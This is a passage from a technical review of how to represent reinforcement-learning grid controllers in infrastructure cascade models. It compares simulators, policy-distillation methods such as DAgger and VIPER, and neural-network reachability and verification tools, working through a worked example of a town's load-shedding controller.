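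Zalavadiya (2025), in *Development of a Reinforcement learning-based Controller using Short-Term PV Forecasts*, linked a Matlab grid model to a Python controller with Mosaik, a tool similar to HELICS. Even in this simple co-simulation, timing mismatches and inconsistent data exchange kept the controller from receiving complete observations, which made training impossible. The same fault is more dangerous with a trained policy, because the network may keep producing plausible actions from incomplete inputs.

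### Comparing the available environments

The modeller can extend the environment in which the policy was trained instead of moving the policy into a new simulator. An environment is a simulator with a standard interface. Its reset function starts a new run, and its step function takes an action and returns the next observation and reward. The main choice is between environments that simulate seconds and those that simulate minutes or longer.

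*Andes_gym* (Cui and Zhang, 2022) simulates how generators speed up and slow down after a sudden change in load, with several simulation steps for each policy decision. In one test, the policy acted 20, 40 or 60 times over five seconds. Acting 20 times brought the grid's frequency closest to normal, with an average error of 0.005 Hz compared with 0.014 Hz for 60 actions, so a policy's decision interval is worth copying exactly. The RLGC Project also simulates these fast dynamics, with controllers that disconnect customers or brake generators in an emergency.

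*PowerGridworld* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) connects controllers for buildings, solar panels and car chargers to OpenDSS, which calculates steady flows in a local distribution network. All the controllers must act at the same fixed interval, and the built-in model of communication between them is limited. *Reinforcement Learning Environment for Cyber-Resilient Power Distribution System* (Sahu, Venkatraman and Macwan, 2023) combines OpenDSS with a simulated data network in which congested channels delay or drop packets. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers five tasks, from operating a transmission grid to powering a data centre, that run entirely on a graphics processor.

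| Environment | Physics | Time scale | Size of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Zhang | Generator dynamics | Fractions of a second | 14 buses |
| RLGC Project | Generator and load dynamics | Seconds | Two-area grid and 39 buses |
| Biagioni and colleagues | Steady flows in a distribution network | Fixed interval chosen by the user | One feeder |
| Sahu and colleagues | Steady flows plus a data network | One switching action at a time | 123 buses |
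| Pan and colleagues | Steady flows and device models | 5 or 30 minutes | 5 to 141 buses |
| Grid2Op | Steady flows with emulated relays | Usually 5 minutes | 14 and 118 substations |

None of these examples includes water or roads. A cascade can also involve both slow and fast processes. Power lines may become overloaded over half an hour before the grid's frequency collapses in seconds. To simulate both, a modeller has to join two simulators and check what inputs the policy receives when one takes over from the other.

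Since version 1.11.0, Grid2Op has had an option that lets a policy disconnect customers without ending the run, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*. The option is off by default, but turning it on makes it possible to run a controller like the town's in Grid2Op.

### What many runs cost

The network itself usually takes little time to run. Abiala and colleagues measured about 1.4 milliseconds per decision on a desktop computer, including the power-flow calculation that produces the line loadings, against 453 milliseconds for the optimisation program. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, policies on the 14-bus grid took 2 to 3 milliseconds. Computing time grows with the number of controllers. In *PowerNet* (2020), computing an action took 7.9 milliseconds with 6 controllers and 35.8 milliseconds with 40.

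The grid calculation can take far longer than the policy. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single simulation step takes 0.11 seconds, so a run of 8,064 steps takes almost 15 minutes. A study of 1,000 disruptions of that length would take about ten days on one processor, and a policy as fast as Abiala and colleagues' would account for only three hours of that. With a faster simulator, the policy can take longer than the grid calculation. Version 1.12.1 of Grid2Op runs 1,220 steps per second on a 118-substation grid when the controller does nothing, according to Ecosyste.ms. At that speed, the grid calculation for the 1,000 runs would take less than two hours, compared with three for the policy.

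Graphics processors can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once. Pan and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of a 118-bus transmission task and reached 53,724 steps per second, compared with 1,649 for the faster of two set-ups that simulated the grid on an ordinary processor. Part of this speed comes from calculating the matrices that describe the grid only once and reusing them. In a cascade, each line trip changes the grid, so a modeller would have to recalculate the matrices and lose some of the speed.

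### What goes wrong in a disruption

A neural network needs a number for every input, even when a sensor has no power. The real system may substitute zero, keep the last reading or hand over to an operator, and the simulation should do the same. Otherwise the simulation software's default applies. In HELICS, for example, a failed sensor's value stays at its last reading. Suppose the town's demand sensor reads 90 MW and fails just before the neighbouring substation does. Whether the system keeps that reading or substitutes zero, the policy disconnects nobody and the town loses power. The policy's output would not look unusual, so the modeller should record which inputs were measured and which were substituted.

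Other measurements arrive with values that the scaling was not designed for. Abiala and colleagues cap each line loading at a maximum, so the policy cannot distinguish a line just above the cap from one far above it. The policy in *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides each voltage by its normal steady value, which gives zero in a district with no power. Das and colleagues warn that a policy controlling an inverter directly may respond unpredictably in situations that were not in its training, and could make the system unstable. The modeller can count the decisions for which at least one input was outside its training range. In the town, ρ is 1.2 and its training range was 0.6 to 1.1, so the count includes every decision after the substation fails. This count is a minimum for the number of decisions made in unfamiliar states,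 because each input can be within its range while the combination is new, as happens when a line is missing.

The power-flow solver may also fail to find a solution, either because the grid cannot carry the demand and the real system would collapse, or because a solution exists but the solver misses it. Grid2Op ends the run in both cases, so a count of ended runs may include numerical failures as well as blackouts. It is better to retry such states from a different starting point or with another solver, and to report the unresolved ones separately. Failures can be harder to notice in PowerZooJax, where the solver for the transmission task always runs for a fixed number of iterations. Its users should check that generation and demand balance before trusting the flows.

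Errors that the policy and the simulation share are the hardest to detect. If a policy trains in a simulator whose relays trip at the wrong loading, it learns to control a grid with those relays, and a cascade study in the same simulator will make it look better than it is. Grid2Op has had relay errors of this kind. Ecosyste.ms lists several corrections to its relay and cascade code in version 1.11.0. Under some settings, relays had disconnected lines at the wrong loading, and a cascade could start at the first observation. A modeller should therefore record the version used for training and check whether later corrections affect the disruption being studied.

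Running the same policy in a second simulator can expose some of these errors. The researchers trained the microgrid controllers in GridLAB-D, which approximates alternating current by its size and phase, then moved them into Hypersim, which calculates the electrical waveforms every 50 microseconds. In both simulators, an attacker changed the voltage settings of the inverters that regulate the microgrids' voltage. When the attacker lowered the settings of all three inverters in Hypersim, the voltages became unstable without the learned controllers and stayed within bounds with them. This is good evidence that the controllers do not depend on GridLAB-D's approximation. However, the researchers gave both simulators identical models of the generators and inverters, so the comparison would miss an error in those models.

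## Replacing the policy with fitted rules or a decision tree

A modeller can replace the policy with a surrogate fitted to it, usually a set of rules or a decision tree. Researchers call this fitting distillation. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether a line's loading is above 0.9. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds the action to take.

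Speed is one reason to replace the policy, but the gain can be tiny. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a tree to a neural network that operates the 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. Including the grid simulation, a step took about 3.1 milliseconds with the network, 3.0 with the tree and 3.8 with a controller that did nothing, so the simulation again accounts for nearly all of the time.

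Engineers can also read a small tree and compare its rules with what they know about the grid. Large trees lose this advantage. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each controller's tree has about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20.

If the vendor keeps the network secret but shares a log of measurements and actions, a model fitted to that log is the closest thing to the controller that modellers can run.

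### Plain imitation

The simplest method is to record the policy at work, collect pairs of states and actions, and fit the tree that disagrees with the fewest of them. Fidelity is then the share of held-back states in which the two choose the same action:

fidelity = matching test states / all test states

This method's weakness is that the surrogate's mistakes lead it into states the policy never visited, where it has no examples to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a surrogate that errs with probability ε in the states the policy visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later states.

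Errors can grow even faster when the action is a continuous quantity, such as the number of megawatts to disconnect. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the policy is smooth and the system is stable. The proof covers smooth imitators that learn only from recordings, so it does not apply to a tree with a fixed action at each leaf, which is not smooth. If the system may be unstable, however, no method that uses recordings alone can avoid exponential growth.

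Their work is more encouraging in two respects. Plain imitation works well if the recordings cover a wide enough spread of states, but a vendor's log of ordinary days will rarely cover enough. The proof for stable systems also assumes that the imitator does not know how the system responds to actions, whereas a modeller has a simulator of it.

### DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation), which requires the ability to query the policy, meaning to give it any state and see its action. The modeller first records the policy's behaviour and fits a surrogate to it. The surrogate then runs the system, and the modeller queries the policy for its action in every state the surrogate reaches. The modeller adds these examples to the data, fits a new surrogate to all of it, and repeats. Finally, the modeller keeps the surrogate that did best in validation.

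With DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the surrogates visit. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the policy makes every later decision. In a cascade, one wrong action can black out the grid, so u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain imitation.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address it with VIPER, which follows DAgger's steps but gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would be costly. The weight of a state s is

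w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the controller takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. V(s) is the total if it follows the policy from the start, so w(s) is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action now. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data, picking states with probability proportional to w(s).

Suppose the reward in the town is minus the megawatts lost. At a demand of 90 MW, the policy loses nothing and the worst action is to disconnect 40 MW, so the weight is 40. At 105 MW, the policy disconnects 5 MW and the worst action is to do nothing and lose all 105 MW, so the weight is 100. The sample will therefore contain the second state two and a half times as often as the first.

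Bastani and colleagues show why matching as many of the policy's actions as possible is a poor goal for a surrogate. In a small constructed problem, one surrogate matches the policy in every state but one and gets no reward, while another differs from it in almost every state and gets nearly the maximum. On a version of the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves) to play perfectly, and DAgger needed one with 7,967.

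When a training method doesn't produce Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the policy's probability for each action instead. The weight then measures how unlikely the policy is to choose the worst action, which may have little to do with megawatts. In an unseen state, both versions of the weight are extrapolations.

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) goes further and scores every action in a state, so that the tree can choose a harmless substitute over a disastrous one. The method works on recordings alone. Li and colleagues object that VIPER adds states the policy might never encounter, and that these states still change the tree. This criticism is fair for a controller in normal service, but a cascade model needs examples from states the policy has never encountered. It is better to choose those states from the disruption under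 study than to let the surrogate's mistakes determine them.

These methods all aim to produce a controller that performs well. VIPER's guarantee, for example, limits how much worse than the policy the tree can be, but not how much better. This suits an engineer who will install the tree, but a modeller needs a tree that fails when the policy fails.

### A tree that outlasted the policy it copied

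Dmitruka and Freivalds's experiment shows how large the difference can be. They trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 256 units for 200,000 steps to choose among 219 actions. They then ran the policy and kept only the states in which some line's loading was above 0.85. For each of these states, they sampled three actions from the policy's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 larger trees to these data.

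The tree chose the policy's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and one of the policy's three most probable actions in 99.9%. The forest has 190,628 nodes, compared with the tree's 199, but it chose the policy's most probable action in only 63.3% of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest blended the conflicting examples, while the small tree chose the most common action.

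They then ran each controller in closed loop on 100 episodes kept out of training. An episode lasts at most three weeks, or 6,048 five-minute steps.

| Controller | Episodes that lasted one week | Episodes completed | Mean steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 26 | 3 | 1,584 |
| Policy | 72 | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 59 | 4,728 |
| Random forest | 85 | 59 | 4,728 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons why the tree outperformed the policy. The policy's training was incomplete, so it could still choose a poor action when several had similar probabilities, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree also learned only from stressed states, and it can easily use the grid's switch positions, which may be a simpler guide to good actions than line loadings.

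If the first explanation is right, part of the lead may have nothing to do with the tree. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* that a policy that always takes its most probable action can perform better or worse than the same policy sampling from its action probabilities. Running the network with its most probable action each time would separate this effect from the effect of the tree.

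The two controllers also differed in their most important input, which was the loading of one line for the policy and whether a certain element was connected to a certain busbar for the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules about switch positions may not hold when the same arrangement occurs under different electrical conditions, which is likely in a disruption. The tree briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its rating in one episode that it completed. Grid2Op allows short overloads, but a model whose relays trip immediately above 1.2 times the rating would disconnect the line, which could start a cascade.

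The tree's longer survival is a benefit to a grid company that installs the tree, but a modeller who uses it to represent the network would underestimate the risk of failure. In these episodes the real controller failed within a week 28 times, whereas a simulation with the tree would predict 15 failures. Over three weeks, it would predict 41 instead of 63. The error occurs even though the tree almost always chose an action that the policy ranked highly.

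### Which way surrogates err

A surrogate can also perform worse than the policy it copies. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that a tree scored 5,023 on a simulated running robot, while the network it copied scored 8,898. On a simulated moon landing, the tree scored higher, with 233 to the network's 149. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) reports that the network outperformed its tree approximations. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a toy version of Pong perfectly in tests. A formal verification tool then found that the paddle can oscillate near the edge of the screen and may miss the ball, a failure that the original network did not have.

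A theoretical limit on the error exists in both directions, but it is very loose. Garrido-Merchán proves that the total rewards of the surrogate and of the policy choosing its top action differ by at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward possible in one step. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. ε is the share of states in which the policy and the surrogate disagree, weighted by how often the policy visits them. At γ = 0.99, the value Dmitruka and Freivalds used in training, the limit is 20,000Rε. Total rewards can't differ by more than 200R anyway, so the limit is useful only when ε is below 1%. A state that the policy almost never visits adds almost nothing to ε, however badly the surrogate behaves there.

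Some methods deliberately improve on the policy. After fitting a list of rules, Garrido-Merchán's program edits them and keeps every edit that raises the reward. When he cut the policy's training short, the edited rules beat it in all 15 runs. A modeller who wants to reproduce the policy should leave out this stage.

### Choosing the surrogate's inputs

An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so a quantity that depends on two inputs can require many tests. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, avoided this by adding an input based on physics. Their task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the new input combines the pole's angle θ with its speed of rotation ω:

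urgency = θ + Kω

where K is a constant. While recording the policy, they also added random noise to its actions, which pushed the pole close to falling and produced examples of recovery. A tree with a depth of only 7 then kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes.

Both ideas would work for a grid. A modeller could add an input such as demand divided by the capacity of the lines still in service, and record how the policy responds to random disturbances. But using a tree had a side effect on the cart. The network adjusted its force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between directions. A similar surrogate in a grid model might repeatedly disconnect and reconnect customers when the real controller would not. Al-Tamari and Kadour say that the pole's motion stayed within safe limits, but they report swings of about 0.5 radians and a failure limit of 0.209 radians, so this claim needs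 checking.

Surrogates with a formula at each leaf can adjust their output smoothly. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate linear formula in each region and lets each test combine several inputs. It matched or beat ordinary trees on nine control tasks, usually with a smaller model. The largest task had 17 inputs, fewer than the 14-bus grid's 20 line loadings alone. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies trees with combined tests to emergency control of power systems.

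The choice of inputs can also determine whether a surrogate works outside its training range. Garrido-Merchán distilled a policy that collects a key and opens a door on an 8-by-8 grid. Rules about the direction of the key or the door also worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, with average scores of 0.947 and 0.988. Trees that tested exact coordinates did as well as these rules on the 8-by-8 grid but scored zero at every other size. In a power model, a rule about the loading of "line 11" has a similar weakness, because it may mean little once that line is out of service.

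### Two surrogates for the town

Suppose a modeller has a log of the town's controller covering demand between 60 and 110 MW, and fits two surrogates. The first is a linear rule that disconnects 100(ρ − 1) MW when ρ is above 1 and nothing otherwise. The second is a tree with three leaves that disconnects nothing when ρ is 1 or less, 5 MW when ρ is above 1 and up to 1.05, and 10 MW when ρ is above 1.05.

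Both keep the town safe at every demand in the log. The line matches the policy exactly. The tree sometimes disconnects up to 5 MW too much, and its average error is 0.5 MW if demand is spread evenly over the range. A modeller who chooses by fidelity will therefore choose the line. At a demand of 120 MW, the results are:

| Representation | Disconnected | Load lost | Hours without water |
|---|---|---|---|
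| The policy itself | 5 MW | 120 MW | 4 |
| Fitted line | 20 MW | 20 MW | 0 |
| Tree | 10 MW | 120 MW | 4 |

The line wrongly predicts that the town survives. The tree predicts the blackout, but only by luck. If the policy had no second term, the log would be the same, but the controller would save the town and the tree would still predict a blackout.

A surrogate's form determines how it extrapolates. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, 2026) explain that a tree with a constant at each leaf cannot predict a value outside the range of its training data, so its predictions flatten. Linear formulas continue their trend, often with unjustified confidence. Andonovikj and colleagues instead put a statistical model at each leaf, whose uncertainty widens as the input moves away from the leaf's training data. The wider uncertainty would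 warn the modeller that 120 MW is unfamiliar, but the central estimate would still come from the trend below 110 MW.

If the modeller can query the policy, a few queries above 110 MW will reveal the flaw, and the modeller can add the results to the data. At 115 MW, for example, the policy disconnects 7.5 MW instead of the 15 MW needed. With the network's weights, the modeller can also work out the exact input regions where the network follows a single formula. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, study such regions in networks with many more inputs and outputs.

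### Checks before using a surrogate

The most important check is closed-loop fidelity. The modeller runs the policy and the surrogate from the same starting states through the same disruptions and compares the load lost in each pair of runs. Comparing averages isn't enough, because the two could fail equally often but in different disruptions. The first cases to look for are those in which the policy fails and the surrogate does not, because the estimate will miss those cascades. A small average error in the actions can't replace this check. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a lower error did not always mean better performance.

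Fidelity on stressed states should be reported separately, because calm states can dominate an average. The modeller can calculate it for each range of line loading and for each outage. Fidelity may also be high because the policy takes one action in most states. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree, the largest leaf shown covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If the test states are distributed in the same way, a rule that always took this action would match the policy in at least 68% of them. The tree's fidelity of 78.3% should therefore be compared with that baseline.

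Finally, to check extrapolation, the modeller increases each important input beyond its training range, alone and together with the others, and plots the surrogate's action beside the policy's. Counting the decisions made outside the training range is as useful for a surrogate as for the policy. With a tree, the program can also check each decision against the training data in the leaf that made it.

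A modeller without access to the policy can't make this comparison, but can fit several surrogates that match the log about equally well and extrapolate differently. In the town, the line and the tree give a range from 20 MW lost and no water interruption to 120 MW lost and four hours without water. The true result could still lie outside such a range, because the real controller may do something that none of the surrogates does.

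## Computing bounds on what the controller can do

The line and the tree fitted to the town's log gave opposite estimates, and neither came with a guarantee. A modeller who has the controller's network can instead compute its behaviour envelope, a set guaranteed to contain every action the controller could take. Programs usually compute an over-approximation of this set, which also includes actions the controller would never take. A blackout is certain if even the most helpful action in the envelope fails to stop it, and the town is safe if even the least helpful action stops it. If some actions in the envelope stop the blackout and others don't, the modeller can't tell which will happen and needs a tighter bound.

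### From a set of states to a set of outcomes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most tools follow. The modeller chooses a set of starting states. For each decision the controller makes, the program then

1. computes a set containing every action the network could return for any state in the current set, and
2. uses the equations of the physical system (the "plant", in control engineering) to compute a set containing every state those actions could lead to by the next decision.

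The new set of states becomes the current set, and the loop repeats. Together, these sets contain the reachable set, meaning every state the system can get into from the starting states. If no state in these sets has an overloaded line, no line will overload.

For a disruption, the starting set gives a range for each quantity the modeller doesn't know, such as demand or wind generation. It can also account for sensor errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) bounds the network's output over every reading that a sensor could give in each true state. Losing a line changes the equations, so an outage can't be expressed as a range, and each one needs its own run.

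Relays add another difficulty. If a line's loading could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05, its relay may or may not trip, so the program has to follow the grid both with and without that line. Ten such lines can produce 1,024 grids to follow.

A policy that picks from a list of actions causes the same kind of branching. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between tools for bounding learned controllers. In one test, an aircraft controller chooses among nine instructions to the pilot. The tool CROWN-Reach bounds the network's score for each instruction and checks whether the network would choose the same one throughout the current set of states. If it could choose either of two, the modeller has to split the set or follow both choices. A grid policy with 219 actions, such as Dmitruka and Freivalds's, would probably need this often.

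### Interval arithmetic in the town

Suppose the modeller knows only that demand will be between 115 and 125 MW after the neighbouring substation fails, so ρ will be between 1.15 and 1.25. The policy's formula, 100·max(0, ρ − 1) − 150·max(0, ρ − 1.1), gives 7.5 MW at ρ = 1.15 and 2.5 MW at ρ = 1.25. The town needs 15 to 25 MW. With two units, the calculation can be done by hand, but a program handling thousands of units needs a general method.

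The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The program replaces every number with its lowest and highest possible values and carries both through the network, one operation at a time. In the town, the first term is between 15 and 25 and the second is between 7.5 and 22.5. The lowest difference is 15 − 22.5 = −7.5, which the controller's lower limit raises to 0, and the highest is 25 − 7.5 = 17.5. The envelope is therefore 0 to 17.5 MW. Since 17.5 MW would be enough at a demand of 115 MW, the calculation is inconclusive.

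The envelope is too wide because the highest difference combines the first term at 125 MW with the second term at 115 MW, and no single demand produces both. Splitting the demand range reduces this error:

| Demand (MW) | First term | Second term | Disconnected (MW) | Needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 to 125 | 15 to 25 | 7.5 to 22.5 | 0 to 17.5 | 15 to 25 |
| 115 to 120 | 15 to 20 | 7.5 to 15 | 0 to 12.5 | 15 to 20 |
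| 120 to 125 | 20 to 25 | 15 to 22.5 | 0 to 10 | 20 to 25 |

For demands from 115 to 120 MW, the controller disconnects at most 12.5 MW but needs to disconnect at least 15 MW. For demands from 120 to 125 MW, it disconnects at most 10 MW but needs to disconnect at least 20 MW. The town therefore loses power at every demand from 115 to 125 MW and goes four hours without water. Running the policy at a thousand demands in that range would suggest the same result, but with an unfamiliar network, these runs could miss a narrow exception between two of the tested demands.

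Before the limit at zero applies, the error at each end of this envelope equals the width of the demand range, so halving the range halves the error. Splitting the range takes little computation here because the policy has one input. Halving the range of every input creates 2ⁿ parts for n inputs, which is more than a million for the 20 line loadings of the 14-bus grid. Tools therefore try to split only the inputs that matter most.

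### Tighter bounds on the network

Interval arithmetic loses the information that both terms depend on the same demand. Linear bounds keep it. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, explain CROWN, a well-established method of this kind. It encloses each unit between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer, until the whole network N lies between two linear formulas in its inputs x:

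A₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂

Interval arithmetic is the special case in which every line is flat. Between 115 and 125 MW, both of the town's units stay switched on, so the lines match the units exactly and the formula becomes 65 − 50ρ. This gives the true range, 2.5 to 7.5 MW, without any splitting.

The lines lose accuracy only where a unit may be on or off. Suppose demand could be anywhere from 105 to 125 MW. The second unit switches on at 110 MW, so one pair of lines must enclose a bend. The upper line joins the unit's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the bend, with any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 gives an envelope of 2.5 to 12.5 MW, while the true range is 2.5 to 10 MW. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath et al., 2025) describes an extension, α-CROWN, that searches for better slopes. In the town the best slope is 2/3, which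 lowers the upper bound to exactly 10 MW.

Mixed-integer encoding gives an exact answer by turning the network into an optimisation problem. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The program adds a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and requires the unit's output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

If b is 1, these conditions force y to equal z, and if b is 0, they force y to be 0. A solver then finds the largest and smallest outputs and the inputs that produce them. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units can create more than a billion cases. Giraud and colleagues write that this usually limits the method to moderately sized networks with linear constraints. The full alternating-current equations are nonlinear and often make the problem intractable.

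Many current tools combine the two approaches. β-CROWN computes linear bounds first. If these are inconclusive, it picks an undecided unit, bounds the "on" and "off" cases separately, and repeats this for any case still unsettled. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer. CORA splits both the inputs and the units, in large batches on a graphics processor, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

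Polynomials can follow a curved response more closely than lines can. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval that always contains the difference between the polynomial and the true value. Earlier tools such as ReachNN fitted a single Bernstein polynomial to the whole network and bounded the error by sampling the inputs. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Wang and colleagues write that such methods cannot handle more than a few inputs.

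POLAR-Express, their own tool, works through the network layer by layer instead. For a unit max(0, z), the Bernstein polynomial p(z) never falls below the unit, and the gap between them is largest at the bend, where it equals p(0). The unit therefore always lies between p(z) − p(0) and p(z). For the town, with demand from 105 to 125 MW, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Disconnected (MW) | Main cost |
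|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 25 | About two evaluations of the network |
| Linear bounds, slope of 1 | 2.5 to 12.5 | Combining the lines through every layer |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 2.5 to 10 | A search for the slopes |
| Second-order Bernstein polynomial | 2.5 to 10.1 | Polynomials in many variables |
| Mixed-integer encoding | 2.5 to 10 | Can double with each undecided unit |

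Here we can't determine even from the exact range whether the town keeps power, because it does at 108 MW and doesn't at 112 MW. Only splitting the demand range can separate the two outcomes.

The type of network can also limit the choice of method. Wang and colleagues found that two of the tools they tested accept only smooth units, so those tools can't handle the max(0, x) units in the town. Support for graph networks, which did best on unfamiliar outages in de Jong and colleagues' tests, is more recent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists it as a feature of the latest version of the tool NNV.

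### Why errors compound over time

So far the town has needed only one decision. In the version of the model that feeds the measured flow to the policy, each cut adds to the last and changes the policy's next input. Suppose the lines hold long enough for five decisions. The table starts from a flow of 115 to 125 MW and uses the network's exact range of actions at every step:

| Decisions made | True range of flow (MW) | Computed range (MW) |
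|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 to 125 | 115 to 125 |
| 1 | 107.5 to 122.5 | 107.5 to 122.5 |
| 2 | 100 to 118.75 | 97.5 to 118.75 |
| 3 | 100 to 113.1 | 87.5 to 118.75 |
| 4 | 100 to 104.7 | 77.5 to 118.75 |
| 5 | 100 | 67.5 to 118.75 |

The true flow settles at 100 MW, but the computed range keeps growing because the program does not track which cut goes with which flow. At the second decision, it subtracts the largest possible cut, 10 MW, from the lowest possible flow, 107.5 MW, although the policy makes that cut only at 110 MW. The result is 97.5 MW, a flow that never occurs. The policy would cut nothing at that flow, so at the next decision the program has to include a cut of zero, and the upper end of the range stops falling. Tightening the bound on the network would not help, because that bound is already exact.

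A related error, called the wrapping effect, comes from the shape of the sets. If a box of possible states rotates as the system evolves, it no longer fits into an upright box of the same size, so the program draws a larger upright box around it and starts the next step from that box.

Lin and colleagues measured how fast such errors grow. They simulated a small rover with a neural-network controller and an obstacle in its path, and computed the set of starting states from which the rover might hit the obstacle. NNV, which passes sets from step to step, produced a set 1.86 times as large as theirs for a half-second horizon and 3.17 times for two and a half seconds. A tighter setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04 but became intractable for longer horizons.

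Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by solving an equation for the danger at every point of a fixed grid of states, so they have no set to pass on. Their grid had 100 points in each of three dimensions. At the same resolution, a model with 16 state variables would need 10³² points, so the method is practical only for small systems.

For larger ones, the alternative is to write every later state as a formula in terms of the starting state. Wang and colleagues call this functional over-approximation, and it is the main reason for using Taylor models. In the town, this would keep each flow connected to its cut. In Wang and colleagues' tests, simply combining a good network verifier with a good tool for the physical system usually gave sets too large to prove anything, even when the bounds on the network alone were fairly tight.

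Functional methods need a lot of computation, though. Verisig 2.0, another tool of this type, took 33 minutes on a cruise-control problem that POLAR-Express finished in under 3 seconds. Jafarpour and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They treat the lower and upper bounds of each state variable as variables themselves, so a single simulation with twice as many variables gives a valid box at every moment. Each run is fast enough that they can split the starting set into many parts.

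### Sizes and horizons that tools have handled

Sasaki and colleagues report the most recent results, from 2026, when four tools attempted 12 standard problems. No controller had more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, although one tool had become much faster.

The largest physical system was a drone with 12 state variables. The tools had to track it for five seconds, during which the controller made 50 decisions. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 parts by dividing only four of the six uncertain variables. JuliaReach succeeded only after the competitors made each starting range 100 times narrower.

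Bounds are harder to compute over long horizons. A controller balancing a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA solved this problem, after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original width. In a spacecraft docking problem with 40 decisions, CORA's reachable sets grew uncontrollably although simulated runs looked stable. The docking problem remains unsolved for the full starting set.

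*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) models four areas of a power grid, each with learned controllers that adjust generation to keep the frequency steady after a change in load. Each area has four state variables, and each neural network has two layers of ten units. Analysing a system like this as a whole is slow, so Gates and colleagues bound each area's reachable states separately, using only the states of that area and its neighbours.

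In a test on a line of five vehicles with learned cruise control, the separate method took 21 seconds and the whole-system method took more than 11 hours, and both gave the same bounds. An infrastructure model has a similar structure, because most components interact directly with only a few others.

The four-area calculation is still much simpler than one for a cascade. It covers only three one-second steps and starts from tiny ranges, from ±0.0000001 for the frequency deviation to ±0.001 for generator power and valve position, in the model's scaled units. The load changes by a known amount, and the equations are linear. The calculation shows that bounds can be computed for a small grid when conditions are known almost exactly, but a disruption can last for hours and begin with demand known only to within several per cent.

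### Bounds for power-flow networks

Modellers can compute bounds for much larger grids if they need to bound only one decision. Giraud and colleagues studied neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that respect a grid's limits. Their grids have 57 to 793 buses. Each network's input is the demand at every load, which can be 60% to 100% of that load's normal maximum.

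Two controller designs have been compared. One outputs generator settings, and a separate solver then finds the line flows. The solver works by repeated approximation, which the bounding method cannot handle, so with this design the method can bound the generator settings but not the line flows. The other design outputs the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give all the line flows.

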